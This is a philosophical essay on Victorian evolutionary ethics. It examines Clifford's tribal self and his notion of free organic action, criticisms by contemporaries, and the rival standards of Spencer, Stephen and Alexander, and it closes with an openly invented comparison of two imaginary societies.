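Clifford wrote that natural selection preserves tribes that have approved "the right things", by which he meant the things that gave a tribe an advantage at the time. By that standard, torture would be right in a hypothetical tribe that raids its neighbours and gains an advantage by torturing its prisoners in public. The torture frightens other tribes out of attacking and binds the young warriors together, so the tribe grows while gentler ones disappear. Its members sincerely approve of the torture, and a warrior who lets a prisoner go feels remorse.

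Clifford had some means of resisting this conclusion. He appealed to a *well-instructed* tribal self, and the warriors may be mistaken about what torture does for them. But if they are not mistaken, instruction will only confirm their approval. He also wrote that a society can be diseased, and that some social diseases consist in "a wrong direction of the conscience". He roughly defined a healthy society as one without any of the states that are clearly diseases. Whoever lists these states must either judge them by their effect on survival, in which case the cruel tribe is healthy, or use another standard that Clifford never stated.

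Clifford's best defence is historical. In "The Ethics of Religion" (1877) he rejected the view that war and slavery had once benefited early societies. He argued that recorded history covers only about two hundred generations, too few for human nature to have changed much, so what harms a society now has probably always harmed societies. If he was right, cruelty never gave a tribe an advantage. He challenged defenders of priesthoods to name a date, latitude and longitude at which priests had done any good, but he offered no such evidence himself about war or slavery. In "Right and Wrong" he had praised the honourable men who administered the Roman Empire, which kept slaves for centuries.

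The defence also makes the wrongness of torture depend on its failure to work, but most people think torturing prisoners would be wrong even if it worked. Clifford could have accepted this and said that torture would be right for that tribe and wrong for us, much as Darwin said of his imaginary people who lived like hive-bees. The English could then condemn the torturers in the name of their own people, while the torturers could condemn the English for softness in the same sense, and neither would be mistaken.

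### The Spectator's objection

An unnamed reviewer in The Spectator attacked "Right and Wrong" on 4 December 1875, within a month of the lecture. The reviewer admired Clifford's clarity and suggested that careful study of the essay might be the best remedy for its errors. But the reviewer said Clifford had produced "a curious parody" of what ninety-nine people in a hundred understand by right and wrong.

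The reviewer also complained that Clifford treated praise as a way to shape future conduct, whereas ordinary people praise someone for what he has done. They do not praise a child who behaved well without any struggle, even if praise would encourage the child to do the same again, because they do not think the child deserves it. The example is a good objection to the view that people praise *in order to* improve behaviour, but Clifford made the weaker claim that praise serves this purpose even when nobody has it in mind. The example does count against his further claim that praise would be unreasonable if it could not affect character.

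The reviewer also raised conflicts between groups. Clifford had admitted that no general rule settles a clash between duty to one's family and duty to one's nation, and that we must choose the lesser evil. The Spectator asked why an individual must always give way to the family if the larger group does not always win. Selection favoured self-interest even before it favoured loyalty. Clifford could answer that conscience judges from the community's point of view, so a preference for oneself is not a moral claim at all. That would explain why we do not call selfishness a duty, but it would not tell a man why he should listen to his conscience or help him choose between his family and his country.

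Truthfulness raised the same difficulty as the cruel tribe. The reviewer argued that, on Clifford's principles, an ancient city had no duty to be truthful to slaves and barbarians, except insofar as lying to them might weaken the citizens' habit of being truthful to one another. The reviewer concluded that Clifford had explained how generations of thinking people came to favour an action but had never asked why it was right, and so had given no account of obligation.

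This is the most important of the criticisms, and Clifford had partly anticipated it. He said that a list of the things in his house differs from a list of the things he wants in it, yet both state facts. Similarly, what people do and what they would morally approve are different facts. Clifford took "what we ought to do" to mean the latter, so he had not simply confused "is" with "ought". But a slave-owner would also morally approve of many things, and we want to know whether he is right to. To answer that, Clifford could appeal only to the function of conscience, which brings back the question of why anyone should want to serve that function.

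The magazine returned to the subject in November 1879, after Clifford's death. T. C. Snow, of St John's College, Oxford, wrote to suggest that Clifford might have kept his faith if Christian teachers had admitted that God created the individual "by the pressure of the tribe". The editor replied that the tribal self was Clifford's "substitute for morality", meant to explain the idea of absolute right and wrong without assuming God. Snow had seen that the tribal history of conscience could be true whether or not God existed.

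### Is the moral self only tribal?

In 1900, the Oxford philosopher and anthropologist R. R. Marett objected in the journal *Mind* to treating the moral self as merely tribal. Reformers are the hardest case for such a view. When some eighteenth-century Quakers condemned the slave trade, most of their countrymen accepted it, and many thought the nation profited from it. If conscience only repeats what the tribe approves, those Quakers had faulty consciences and the slave traders had sound ones.

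Clifford gave the best answer himself when he told readers to distinguish the tribal self carefully from society and denied that public approval makes an action right. He also held that the tribal self became wider and more abstract as tribes joined into nations, and that "in the highest natures the tribal self is incarnate in nothing less than humanity". On this account, the Quakers were judging on behalf of a larger community than their neighbours were.

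This describes reformers convincingly, but it does not fit Clifford's theory of the tribal self's origin. He defined a tribe as a group that is large or small enough, in the circumstances, for selection to preserve or destroy it as a whole. Humanity does struggle with its environment, as Clifford noted, and might perish, but a conscience that serves all mankind cannot have spread by helping one mankind outlast others, because there is only one. Darwin's explanation, that sympathy widens as people reason about who their fellows are, suits the Quakers better. Clifford also did not say what makes such people the "highest natures". It can hardly be their usefulness to the tribe, since a tribe at war may do better with men who care only for their own side.

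### Origin, criterion or definition?

Clifford plainly made the origin claim in both papers. He also made the criterion claim, most directly when he wrote that we rightly train our consciences by learning to approve what gives the community an advantage. The evidence that he made the definition claim is much weaker. In "Right and Wrong" he declined to begin with a definition of virtue, and compared moralists who do so with Thales, the early Greek philosopher who said everything was water. He defined right actions as those a well-instructed tribal self would like, which identifies rightness with a kind of informed approval. Such approval is a natural property, but a psychological one that isn't defined by survival or organisation.

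One passage suggests that Clifford took the community's advantage to be more than a reliable sign of rightness. He said that the very nature of right and wrong condemns, *a priori*, anyone who makes a deity's or monarch's will the standard. If advantage were only a sign, as red litmus is of acid, he could not have dismissed its rivals so quickly. But he explained the remark by saying that we could likewise reject the idea that the best palate prefers pretty food, once we know that taste is a matter of digestion. People had to discover what taste is for, so the passage is better read as a confident use of the criterion. In any case, both papers are about which actions are right and which conscience is best, and Clifford did not define goodness itself until 1877.

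## Clifford's definition of good as free organic action (1877)

By 1875 Clifford had explained what conscience is for and which actions are right. He turned to what makes an action good in "Cosmic Emotion", one of the last things he wrote, published in 1877 in the *Nineteenth Century*, a monthly review. Leslie Stephen and Frederick Pollock reprinted it two years later in Clifford's *Lectures and Essays*. The essay combines his earlier ideas that living things improve by acting from within and that life in a community produced conscience.

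### The two cosmic emotions

Clifford took the phrase "cosmic emotion" from Henry Sidgwick and used it for a feeling about the sum of things, seen as an ordered whole. One kind concerns the universe around us. A person has it when she combines her most general ideas of everything that happens, balances the feelings these events give her, and adds the sense of vastness that comes from trying to picture all of existence. The other concerns the "universe of our own souls". Here she considers all human actions and the feelings that go with them, looks for the widest generalisation that expresses the character of the actions we call good, and contemplates it with a similar sense of vastness. Mackowiak (2006), in *The Poetics of Mid-Victorian Scientific Materialism in the Writings of John Tyndall*, notes that Clifford's examples were a sky full of stars and the human moral faculty.

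Clifford thought that people's feelings about the world depend on what they believe it to be, so when their knowledge changes, their old feelings may no longer fit what they believe. A farmer who believes God sends each thunderstorm may kneel when he hears one, but his granddaughter, who has learned about electric charge, cannot feel quite as he did. Some people in her position are glad there is more to discover, while others decide that learning can stir no feelings. Clifford had been hopeful since he was a student. Wilhelm (2017), in *Evolutionary Aestheticism*, quotes a Cambridge notebook in which he wrote that science strips the gilding from nature but gives us a more glorious picture in its place.

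Some critics rejected the comfort Clifford offered. Mackowiak describes a satirical novel by W. H. Mallock in which a character gazes at the sky and cries, "Oh, important All! oh, important Me!" Mallock argued elsewhere that the knowledge which had enabled scientists to destroy religion did not qualify them to replace it. Robert Watson, a clergyman, complained in 1888 that in a universe of ceaseless force a man is nothing. But Clifford's ethics does not depend on this comfort. He had written in another essay that the final ruin of the earth is a sad thought but "has nothing to do with right or wrong".

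### From living things to good actions

Near the end of the essay, Clifford summed up his argument. It has five steps:

1. Organic action, which arises from within a living whole, has shaped the evolution of life and all the works of life.
2. Organic action is free, because freedom is action from within.
3. In a society, freedom is the organic action of the society as such, which Clifford called the Republic.
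4. The practice of working together in society has created conscience and intellect, which form an inner core in the human mind.
5. Action that conscience prompts and reason guides comes from this core, so it is free in the highest sense, and it is "good in the ethical sense".

The claim about evolution needs something like the law Clifford proposed in an 1868 lecture, that lasting, advantageous changes come from an organism's own activity. According to *Professor Clifford's Lectures and Essays*, The Times' review of the collection, his views did not change substantially between that lecture and "Cosmic Emotion". The law is doubtful, since the environment strongly affects which variations last. Someone who rejected it could still think it good to act from conscience, and would lose only the suggestion that moral goodness is the latest form of something that has been improving life from the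 beginning.

Organic action is free only if freedom depends on whether an action starts inside the thing that acts. In this sense a bean is free when it sprouts and a heart is free when it beats, though neither chooses anything. Clifford could accept this, because he had argued in 1875 that people are free when their actions come from their own character, even though those actions have causes. But few actions start wholly from within; a bean, for example, sprouts partly because rain has fallen. So this kind of freedom comes in degrees, and it will often be hard to say how free an action is.

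Clifford's Republic requires society to be a living whole, with an inside and an outside. By "Republic" he meant more than a country without a king, since he called it the embodiment of freedom "in its highest external type". He thought people were not yet ready for it. Mackowiak quotes his warning that society needs much patient practice of comradeship before it can organise itself by reason, although "the kingdom of Man is at hand". A society can be free in this sense even when its members are not. If a parliament that no foreigner controls votes for a tax, the country is acting from within, but a shopkeeper who opposed the tax and pays it for fear of prison is acting under pressure from outside.

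Clifford called cooperation "band-work". To show that band-work created conscience, he needed his 1875 history, in which competition between tribes produced the tribal self. He also needed conscience and reason to differ in origin and nature from "the merely animal passions and perceptions". Darwin had drawn this line less sharply, because he derived conscience from social instincts that many animals share. Clifford's account faces a further difficulty because a person's tribe is part of his surroundings. If a boy's parents thrash him for lying and praise him for owning up, his conscience comes from outside, so it isn't obvious why his honesty twenty years later should count as action from within.

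Clifford answers immediately after his account of goodness that when we act with the most perfect freedom, "it is not we that act, but Man that worketh in us". He was adapting St Paul, who told the Philippians that God was at work in them, and he replaced God with Man. If humanity is the whole that acts, the boy's parents and his conscience are both part of it, so his honesty does come from within. But the freedom then seems to belong to humanity rather than to the boy.

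The final step needs another premise, because appetites also come from within. A hungry man who takes a loaf when nobody is looking acts on his own impulse. Clifford ranked conscience and reason above such impulses because they are "the universal part in every one of us" and carry the struggles of countless generations. But hunger is just as universal and much older. Something else must distinguish conscience, such as its concern for other people or its ability to judge our appetites. Either would be a good reason to admire what conscience prompts us to do, but neither has much to do with coming from within, so Clifford's conclusion depends much more on conscience than on freedom.

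### Definition, criterion or ideal

Clifford's words "this at last is good in the ethical sense" may look like a definition. He seems to have worked through lesser senses of freedom until he reached the one that moralists care about. If he did mean that being good is the same as being free in this way, then he was defining "good", and his definition is open to Moore's 1903 question of whether someone who understands all the words can still sensibly ask if such action is good.

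But people who write that something "is good" are usually describing it, not defining goodness. "Honesty is good" does not mean that goodness is honesty. Clifford also said at the start of the essay that he was looking for a generalisation about the actions "which we call good", so he could already identify many good actions and wanted to find what they have in common. A feature found this way may be only a sign of goodness, as red litmus is a sign of acid, so the text fits a criterion of goodness better than a definition.

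Even as a criterion, Clifford's sentence covers only some cases. It says that action from conscience and reason is good, but leaves open whether anything else is. A woman who pulls a stranger's child from under a cart before she has time to think does something good, but not under the guidance of reason, unless Clifford counted reflexes trained by conscience. A child's recovery from a fever is also good, even if nobody caused it.

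Readers can also take Clifford to be describing an ideal. He wrote of being free "in the highest sense", which suggests that freedom comes in degrees. On this reading, he was recommending a life guided less by fear and imitation and more by considered conscience. An ideal does not have to cover every case, and this one is attractive. But a man who prefers to live quietly and do what his neighbours do would want a reason to adopt it, and the history of conscience does not provide one.

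The Times reviewer was more interested in whether Clifford's ethics could guide anyone, and pointed out that older moral systems gave definite rules, whereas Clifford told people to promote the efficiency and development of the social organism. Survival is nature's only test of efficiency, and its result comes too late to help a town council decide whether to build a school. According to the reviewer, Clifford sensed this problem and tried to solve it by distinguishing inner from outer change. A variation would be good to the extent that it came from within, which people could judge before they saw the results.

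This would be an advantage if the test gave the right answers, but often it doesn't. Suppose surgeons operate with dirty hands until an inspector forces them to wash. The change comes from outside, but it saves lives. Clifford might have replied that washing becomes the surgeons' own practice once they understand the reason for it. But people also come to accept bad practices that others have forced on them, and may think they understand the reasons for those too.

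The contrast between inner and outer also gives different results from Clifford's 1875 standard, the community's advantage in the struggle for existence. Suppose the citizens of a small nation debate carefully, consult their consciences and decide to fight an invader they cannot defeat, who then destroys them. They acted freely and well by the 1877 standard, but by the 1875 standard they approved the wrong thing, unless their example helped some larger community. Clifford probably expected the two standards to agree, since he believed that action from within is what makes living things advance, but he has to choose between them if that belief is mistaken.

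### Moral ideas for people like ourselves

Immanuel Kant held that the moral law binds all rational beings, and that a person should act only on maxims she could will to be universal laws. Clifford thought this was no longer possible, because human nature and conduct change slowly but constantly. He concluded that no moral rule could hold "at all times and places for all rational beings". He thought our rules apply only to people practically identical with us, and that the next generation will have a slightly different idea of good and bad actions.

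Clifford compared this to science, where every picture of the universe is provisional, but the parallel is not exact. Early in the nineteenth century, the chemist John Dalton thought a particle of water was one atom of hydrogen joined to one of oxygen. Later chemists corrected this to two atoms of hydrogen, but water itself had not changed. Clifford thought that human nature does change, so an old moral maxim that no longer holds may have been quite right for the people who lived by it.

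A definition can be provisional in the way Dalton's formula was, because anyone who proposes an identity may be wrong. But if being good is the same thing as coming from conscience and reason, the definition cannot be provisional in Clifford's sense, true for one generation and not the next. Clifford could have kept the formula fixed and let its content vary. Good action might always be action from conscience and reason, even though different generations have different consciences, just as "the speed limit is the highest speed the law allows" is true of every road even though the limit itself differs.

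However, Clifford applied his warning to "whatever general conception we may form of good actions and bad ones", and his own formula is one such conception. Unless he meant to exempt it, he was offering a generalisation about what is good for people like his readers. This is probably the best evidence that he was not defining goodness.

How much this limits moral criticism depends on how alike people have to be for the same maxims to apply to them. If human nature has hardly changed in recorded history, as Clifford argued in "The Ethics of Religion", Roman slave-owners were enough like him for his maxims to apply to them. But a conqueror could also use the idea as an excuse, claiming that he is a different sort of man and that ordinary maxims don't apply to him. Clifford would need to say which differences between people matter, and why.

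He also wavered between the view that moral ideas improve over time and the view that they merely change to suit each generation, which would not be progress. He described our moral ideas as incomplete, like our scientific ones, and said that the incompleteness of science includes "a stretching out for something better to come". If our grandchildren's moral ideas will be better than ours, there must be a standard for comparing them that is not valid only for us. Clifford could have used his six marks of a higher organism as that lasting standard, and said that a later conscience is better when it belongs to a more organised society. Organisation would then be the final test of goodness, and conscience would be good only as a means to it.

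### A soldier and a town

Suppose an army drills a recruit to fire on command without thinking, and an officer orders him to shoot an unarmed prisoner. If he fires out of habit, the action originates with the officer, and the recruit is almost as much an instrument as his rifle. His conscience and reason play no part in the action, so it is not free in Clifford's highest sense. Clifford's account gives a sensible result in this case and explains why people find this kind of obedience disturbing.

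Training does not always have this effect. A member of a lifeboat crew also learns to obey at once, because a storm leaves no time for argument. But she joined out of concern for drowning sailors, understands why the crew needs discipline, and would refuse an order to leave survivors behind for no reason. She can still act on her conscience and reason, while the recruit has lost that power, at least for the moment. This fits Clifford's view in 1868 that a mind must stay plastic and not harden into fixed habits. He could justifiably have called her obedience free and the recruit's unfree, even though other people trained them both.

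The harder case is a second soldier who also shoots the prisoner, but after thinking about it. He loves his comrades, believes that loyalty to them is his highest duty, and reasons that an army falls apart when men choose which orders to follow. He acts from conscience, guided by reason, and his loyalty too came from band-work. Clifford could say that the soldier has reasoned badly or that his conscience is too narrow, and he may well be right. But he would then be criticizing what the soldier's conscience approves, and for that he needs a standard for consciences beyond the fact that they are the man's own.

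The same trouble arises with whole societies. Suppose the citizens of an independent town trust one another and settle everything by debate in an assembly. They vote to drive out a religious minority, though no foreign power has pressed them to do it and no tyrant has misled them. In Clifford's terms, the vote looks like the organic action of a society as such, and the town looks like a small Republic.

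Clifford could have replied that the minority are part of the town, so that for them the expulsion is force from outside, and the town is not acting as a whole. But a town that locks up a burglar also uses force against one of its own members. He could also have replied that persecutors are seldom guided by reason. That is often true, as when people believe that their neighbours have poisoned the wells, but it does not apply to citizens who have their facts right and simply prefer to live among people of their own faith.

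A reply closer to Clifford's own interests is that persecution makes a society rigid. Wilhelm stresses how much Clifford valued what he called "absolute receptivity", an openness to every influence without permanent bias towards any. A town that expels people for their opinions will hear fewer new ideas and find it harder to change. This is a good argument for tolerating dissenters like Clifford, but a much weaker one for tolerating a minority who cling to old customs and oppose every novelty, because the town might become more open to change without them.

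Clifford's best reply is that conscience represents all humanity, while the townspeople acted only for the town. A conscience that included everyone would not allow citizens to ruin the minority for the sake of comfort. Most people would agree, but this reply makes concern for everyone the difference between the good act and the bad one. Acting from within cannot be the difference, because the town would have acted from within whether it drove out the minority or voted to protect them.

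### Was Clifford a hedonist?

Hedonists hold that pleasure is the only thing good in itself. Philosophers of self-realisation, such as T. H. Green, held that the good is the full development of a person's true self. In 1886 a reviewer in the journal *Mind*, discussing a book by the Scottish philosopher W. R. Sorley, placed Clifford between these two views.

The case for calling Clifford a hedonist rests mainly on his 1875 papers, where he defined ethics by a special kind of pleasure and displeasure. But he treated this pleasure as a guide to right conduct, like a taste for wholesome food, and did not say it made conduct right. He also made the efficiency of citizens the end of right action, whereas a hedonist could value efficient citizens only for the pleasure they produced.

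Clifford was nearer to the philosophers of self-realisation in 1877, when he wrote of an inner core that "constitute[s] the soul or spirit of man" and called action from it the highest freedom. Green might have written something similar, though he would have denied that natural history could explain such a core. Clifford's self is less personal than "self-realisation" suggests, since Man is at work in it, and there is no final self to realise because human nature keeps changing. The reviewer's "between" is fair if it means that Clifford belonged to neither school, but he was much further from hedonism.

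Pleasure has a larger place in Wilhelm's interpretation. Wilhelm counts Clifford among the "evolutionary aesthetes", writers who hoped people would advance by enjoying beauty and cultivating taste, where Darwin's theory seemed to offer only violent competition. In this reading, Clifford had an ethics of freedom from convention and from the pressure of nature, and he thought individuals could help the species evolve by staying open to new ideas and experiences. He shared some of these hopes with the critic Walter Pater and the poet Algernon Charles Swinburne. Swinburne's "Hymn of Man" (1871) ends by glorifying Man as "the master of things", and Clifford called Swinburne's poetry "splendid" in "Cosmic Emotion".

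Wilhelm's interpretation explains why Clifford's essay on ethics is about an emotion, and why he thought a scientific view of the world could be beautiful. It also clarifies his idea of reason. Wilhelm quotes an 1872 article in which Clifford said that a poet who remakes old forms for a new age is using scientific thought, so the reason that guides good action may include invention as well as calculation.

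Wilhelm's interpretation fits the student notebook and the 1868 lecture better than it fits Clifford's later ethics. Clifford used natural selection in the lecture to explain the markings of butterflies, although Wilhelm writes that he dismissed it there. In 1875 Clifford attributed the tribal self to competition between tribes. In "Cosmic Emotion," a person becomes free by acting from the part of the mind that she shares with everyone else, which exists because her ancestors had to work together, so this freedom is not mainly a matter of individual taste.

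## Rival evolutionary standards: Spencer, Stephen and Alexander (1879–1889)

A few months after Clifford's death in March 1879, Herbert Spencer published *The Data of Ethics*, the first part of a full system of ethics based on evolution. He explained that he had written it out of order because his health might fail, and he regarded all his earlier volumes as preparation for his ethics. He also thought the work was urgent because people were ceasing to believe that moral rules came from God, and he feared that the old rules would decay before anyone found a scientific basis for new ones. Leslie Stephen in 1882 and Samuel Alexander in 1889 also looked for a basis for ethics in evolution, but the three men arrived at different standards.

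### Spencer on more and less evolved conduct

Spencer defined conduct as acts adjusted to ends, which excludes purposeless movements such as those in a fit. He considered conduct more evolved when the adjustments are better and more numerous. A microscopic creature swims about at random until it meets food or a predator. A cod does a little better, but has to lay a million eggs for two to reach breeding age. An elephant finds food at a distance, picks out the edible branches, warns the herd of danger and brushes off flies with a bough, and it usually lives far longer than either.

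Spencer estimated the amount of life by multiplying its length by its breadth, meaning how much activity goes on at a time. He included breadth because an oyster may outlive a cuttlefish but does much less in any given hour. He did not specify a unit for breadth.

For Spencer, the most evolved conduct serves three ends: the individual's own life, the rearing of young, and the lives of others. A hawk can't reach this level, because it feeds its brood by killing small birds. Spencer argued that whenever one creature's success means another's failure, there is room for a change that would make "the totality of life greater". He concluded that conduct can reach the limit of its evolution only in permanently peaceful societies whose members also help one another. But natural selection does not select for the greatest total of life. If hawks that kill more songbirds raise more young, their habits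 will spread, however many songbirds die.

Spencer also applied his general formula for evolution, with its differentiation and integration, to the movements that make up conduct. He thought that moral conduct was more coherent, more definite and more varied than immoral conduct. An honest man pays exactly what he owes and arrives on time, so other people can predict what he will do. If he is also a good father and an active citizen, he does more kinds of things than a man who looks after only himself. These marks are poor guides on their own. An embezzler who keeps two sets of accounts for twenty years must also be punctual and exact, and busier than an honest clerk. Spencer could condemn him for damaging other people's lives, but he would then be judging by the amount of life rather than by how the conduct is organised.

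### Where Spencer relies on pleasure

Spencer connected evolved conduct with good conduct by looking at how people use the word "good". A good knife cuts, a good umbrella keeps off the rain, and a good jump achieves the jumper's aim. He argued that conduct, too, is good when it suits its ends. Since the ends people care about are their own lives, their children's and their neighbours', he concluded that the conduct they call good is the more evolved conduct.

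Spencer saw that anyone who thinks life a misfortune will blame whatever prolongs it, so before calling evolved conduct good we have to ask, "Has evolution been a mistake?" He answered that pessimists and optimists both think life is worth having only if it brings more pleasure than pain, and that they disagree about whether it does. People who call life-preserving conduct good are therefore assuming that life is pleasant on the whole. He concluded that "the good is universally the pleasurable". His whole case for treating evolution as good depends on that assumption, because if life were mostly painful, more of it would be worse.

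Spencer supported the step by imagining that familiar acts had the opposite effects. Nobody would treat assault or theft as a crime, he argued, if wounds felt pleasant and left people better able to work, or if a man were delighted to have his pocket picked because it improved his prospects. But the victims in these cases both feel pleasure and become better equipped to live, so the examples cannot show which of the two matters. He needed a case that separated them, such as a wound that feels pleasant but cripples. Most people would still object to inflicting one. Spencer would presumably have said that the victim loses pleasure later, which may be true, but he would have had to argue for it separately.

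Spencer also had a biological reason to think that pleasure and life go together. He took pleasure to be a feeling that a creature tries to have and keep, and pain one that it tries to get rid of. Animals that enjoyed what harmed them and avoided what helped them would soon die out. The survivors must therefore have feelings that, on average, lead them towards what keeps them alive. He blamed exceptions, such as drunkards and people who have to wear themselves out to support a family, on changed conditions. Human beings had moved from wandering and hunting to towns and trade, and they could not fully adapt to peaceful work while they still had to fight wars.

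This argument explains why eating is pleasant and burns hurt, but it does not show that life contains more pleasure than pain. Suppose a deer is hungry or frightened for most of the day and feels brief relief when it feeds in safety. Its feelings steer it towards grass and away from wolves, so natural selection would preserve them, even though the deer suffers more than it enjoys. Spencer expected human beings to do better in time, because he believed that any kind of action could become pleasant once the right structures had developed. Anyone who doubts this forecast has no reason yet to think that more evolved conduct is better.

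For Spencer, being more evolved is a criterion of good conduct, in the sense used earlier, and it works only while life is pleasant. His claim about pleasure is closer to a definition, because he said he was looking for the "essential meaning" of the word "good" and called pleasure an element that nobody could remove from the idea of a moral aim. But pleasure could be one element of that idea without being all of it, and by "universally" he may have meant only that everything good is pleasant. Moore examined these passages in 1903.

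Spencer ultimately valued the lives of individuals, and he valued a society's survival as a means to theirs. He therefore ranked the life of a society above the lives of its members only while other societies threatened it. Once wars ended, he thought, nobody would have to make sacrifices for society's survival.

### Absolute and relative ethics

Spencer called an action absolutely right if it produces pleasure and causes no pain to anyone. One of his examples is a healthy mother feeding a healthy baby, which gives both of them pleasure and does the baby good. Another is a bystander who catches someone about to fall. Most actions cause some pain, so they can at best be the least wrong available, or "relatively right". Dismissing a servant who steals is right in this sense if keeping him would cause more suffering.

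Spencer thought that in countless cases no method could settle which choice is least wrong. He described a tenant farmer whose landlord will evict him if he votes for the party he believes in. The farmer's vote might just decide the election, and if every tenant gave way the country would get different laws. But he may be unable to feed his children if he loses the farm.

Spencer thought that moralists should begin with absolute ethics, which describes how completely adapted people would behave in a completely evolved society. He compared this to mechanics, where students first work out the law of the lever for a perfectly rigid bar, and engineers then allow for bending and friction. Henry Sidgwick had already objected that moralists want to know what people ought to do in the actual world. Spencer replied that astronomers had to understand circles and ellipses before they could describe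 the real paths of the planets.

The comparison fails when corrections are needed. An engineer can measure friction and calculate its effect, but Spencer gave no rule for how far to depart from the ideal code when other people do not follow it. A society of perfectly adapted people would need no police, but a real town would not necessarily get closer to that ideal by dismissing half its constables.

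### Stephen and the health of the social tissue

Stephen grew up a utilitarian and a disciple of John Stuart Mill, but changed his mind after reading Darwin and Spencer. In *The Science of Ethics* (1882), he wrote that Spencer had come to ethics after surveying all of science, whereas he himself had surveyed only ethics, from within. He agreed with Spencer that evolution bears on morality, but his standard was the health of society rather than the amount of life.

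Stephen distinguished a society's organs from its tissue. An army is a nation's organ for fighting, and one can work out from that job what discipline the soldiers need. The social tissue, from which people form armies, courts and churches, consists of the people themselves, with the customs and instincts that enable them to live together. Family life does most to form these customs and instincts. The tissue has no outside job, so he treated it as both means and end.

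Stephen's discussion of punishment shows why he thought the social tissue more basic than the state. A judge can have a murderer hanged only if the hangman obeys the judge. If the hangman obeys because he fears someone else, that person must have a reason to obey too. Stephen compared this to the nursery rhyme about the old woman who could not get her pig to move until she found a helper who would act without being forced. Every state must therefore contain some people who cooperate willingly, out of loyalty, trust or respect for order.

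Stephen argued that the moral law is roughly a statement of some of the conditions that keep the social tissue alive. Its rules apply to everybody, unlike those of a profession, so they must concern qualities that people need simply as members of a society. Efficient societies normally outlast inefficient ones, so a society that has survived probably has most of these qualities. But the match is only approximate, because societies have survived with very different moral codes.

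Stephen distinguished the cause of a moral feeling from a person's reason for acting on it. No society could last if mothers did not love their children, and this is why maternal love exists and counts as a virtue. But a mother sits up with a sick child because she loves the child, not to help society survive, and she needs no further reason. Stephen could therefore hold that morality serves social health without claiming that good people aim at it.

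### Health against happiness

The utilitarians told people to produce as much happiness as possible. Stephen thought this rule was adequate for most decisions, and even said that every actual reform depends on showing that some practice causes misery. He called the rule "instantaneous morality" because it works when human character and the structure of society are more or less fixed. Over longer periods both change, and so does what makes people happy, so two societies at different stages are not like two machines that make the same product with different efficiency.

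Stephen's alternative was to judge a society by its health. The advice "get as much pleasure as you can" is little use to anyone planning a life. "Keep healthy" is a better rule, and healthy people generally enjoy themselves more. He thought the same was true of societies. His example was people who wanted to relax the law against divorce because it made some couples wretched. He accepted that their misery counted in favour of a change, but he wanted reformers to consider how the change would affect families in general, including the kind of people who would grow up in them.

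It is hard to know when a society is healthy. Doctors have seen enough human bodies to know how a heart should beat and roughly how long it should last, but societies are few and have no normal lifespan. The Spectator's *Mr. Leslie Stephen's "Science of Ethics"*, a two-part review from June 1882, first complained that Stephen had ignored what is most distinctive about moral obligation. The second part objected that his theory requires us to be better at judging what makes a society healthy than at judging what is moral, when in fact we are worse at it. It cited Socrates, whose morality seemed to conflict with the health of Greek society.

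Stephen had a partial answer, since he thought ordinary people follow their consciences and do not need to diagnose society. But someone like Socrates wants to know whether the accepted morality is right, and for him the test of social health is very hard to apply. In practice Stephen would have told him to look for the misery the accepted morality caused, which is again the utilitarian test.

Stephen called social health a criterion, which is the best description of it. He wrote that the moral law must at least state the conditions of social vitality, though it might do more. He defined the virtuous man as the one who corresponds to the best social type, but this leaves "best" unexplained. He also relied on happiness to explain why anyone should want society to survive. If survival meant continued misery, he wrote, "we could not reasonably desire existence".

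### Alexander on equilibrium and the struggle of ideals

Samuel Alexander, a fellow of Lincoln College, Oxford, had trained on Aristotle and Hegel. In *Moral Order and Progress* (1889), he reported that the biological ideas in modern ethics had, on the whole, fulfilled what he had learned from the older philosophers. He divided his subject into moral order, which concerns what goodness is at any one time, and moral progress, which concerns how it changes.

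Alexander concluded that goodness means equilibrium "and nothing more than this equilibrium", a plainer claim to define goodness than Spencer or Stephen made. In one person's life, an act is good when it balances with everything else the person has to do. A medical student who reads until midnight may be acting well, but not if she never sleeps and stops visiting her sick father. In a society, each person has definite work that fits in with the work of the rest, and badness is a failure of this balance. The elements in balance are people's wills, so equilibrium is a property of both individual conduct and a social order.

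Alexander treated the other standards as incomplete versions of his own. He held that health is only a form of equilibrium and that victory over rivals is not the goal of morality. He included pleasure in the standard but thought that pleasures differ in quality, so nobody can tell which collection of pleasures to aim at without first knowing what is good. He also rejected the idea of a final, completely adapted life, which Spencer had used to describe absolute ethics. In Alexander's view, good conduct creates new wants that the existing order cannot satisfy, and the moral ideal has to change to meet them.

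Alexander explained these changes by comparing a moral ideal with a species. A reformer's new ideal competes with the accepted one and wins if it suits people well enough to attract most of them. The line between good and bad then moves, and evil is a "defeated variety", some of it left over from what used to be good. Duelling fits this description well, since many gentlemen once thought that honour required it and later generations saw it as a crime. Unlike in a struggle between animals, the losers did not have to die, because a man could give up duelling and adopt the new ideal. Alexander's own illustration was tenderness for the weak, which can spread as an ideal even if weak people would lose every fight.

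Both parts of Alexander's theory face an objection. A slave-owning society may be well balanced, with definite work for everyone and very little unrest. Alexander could say that the owners have crushed the slaves' wills rather than brought them into balance with their own. That is convincing when the slaves obey out of fear, but less so when their upbringing has taught them to accept their place. An ideal may also win because its supporters control the schools. Alexander took up two serious questions for his view, whether we should simply join the winning side and why we should not win by cruelty. If goodness were whatever balance people finally settled into, a reformer could not know she was right until she had won.

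### Two invented societies

Two imaginary societies, compared using invented numbers and deliberately crude measures, show how far these standards can conflict. Port is a trading city with many specialised workers. Valley is a group of farming villages where most people do several jobs.

| Standard | Invented measure | Port | Valley | Ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Number of different occupations | 200 | 20 | Port |
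| Amount of life | Average years lived × pursuits in a typical week | 50 × 12 = 600 | 60 × 8 = 480 | Port |
| Fitness | Children per couple who grow up and have children | 1.8 | 2.6 | Valley |
| Social health | Disasters out of ten from which shared life recovers | 9 | 6 | Port |
| Pleasure | Hours of pleasant feeling minus hours of unpleasant feeling per day | 1 | 3 | Valley |

Port's figure for the amount of life depends on how an investigator counts its pursuits. One who treats buying, selling and bookkeeping as a single activity might find nine pursuits instead of twelve. Port's score would then fall to 450, below Valley's, although nobody's life had changed.

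The fitness figures also bear on health. If nobody moves in or out and these rates continue, each generation in Port will be nine-tenths the size of the last, so its population will halve in about seven generations. Valley's will grow by three-tenths each generation. A follower of Stephen might call Port healthy because it recovers well from epidemics and bad harvests, or unhealthy because it is slowly disappearing.

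Spencer would have to choose between the amount of life, which favours Port, and pleasure, which favours Valley. He could say that the people of Port have not yet adapted to city life and will come to enjoy it. If they never do, he should prefer Valley, because he valued life for its pleasantness. Stephen would probably refuse to compare the two figures for pleasure, because the societies are at different stages and their people enjoy different things. Alexander would look at how well people's work and wants fit together, which none of these measures records directly. Clifford would ask whether people act from conscience and reason, which the table also omits.

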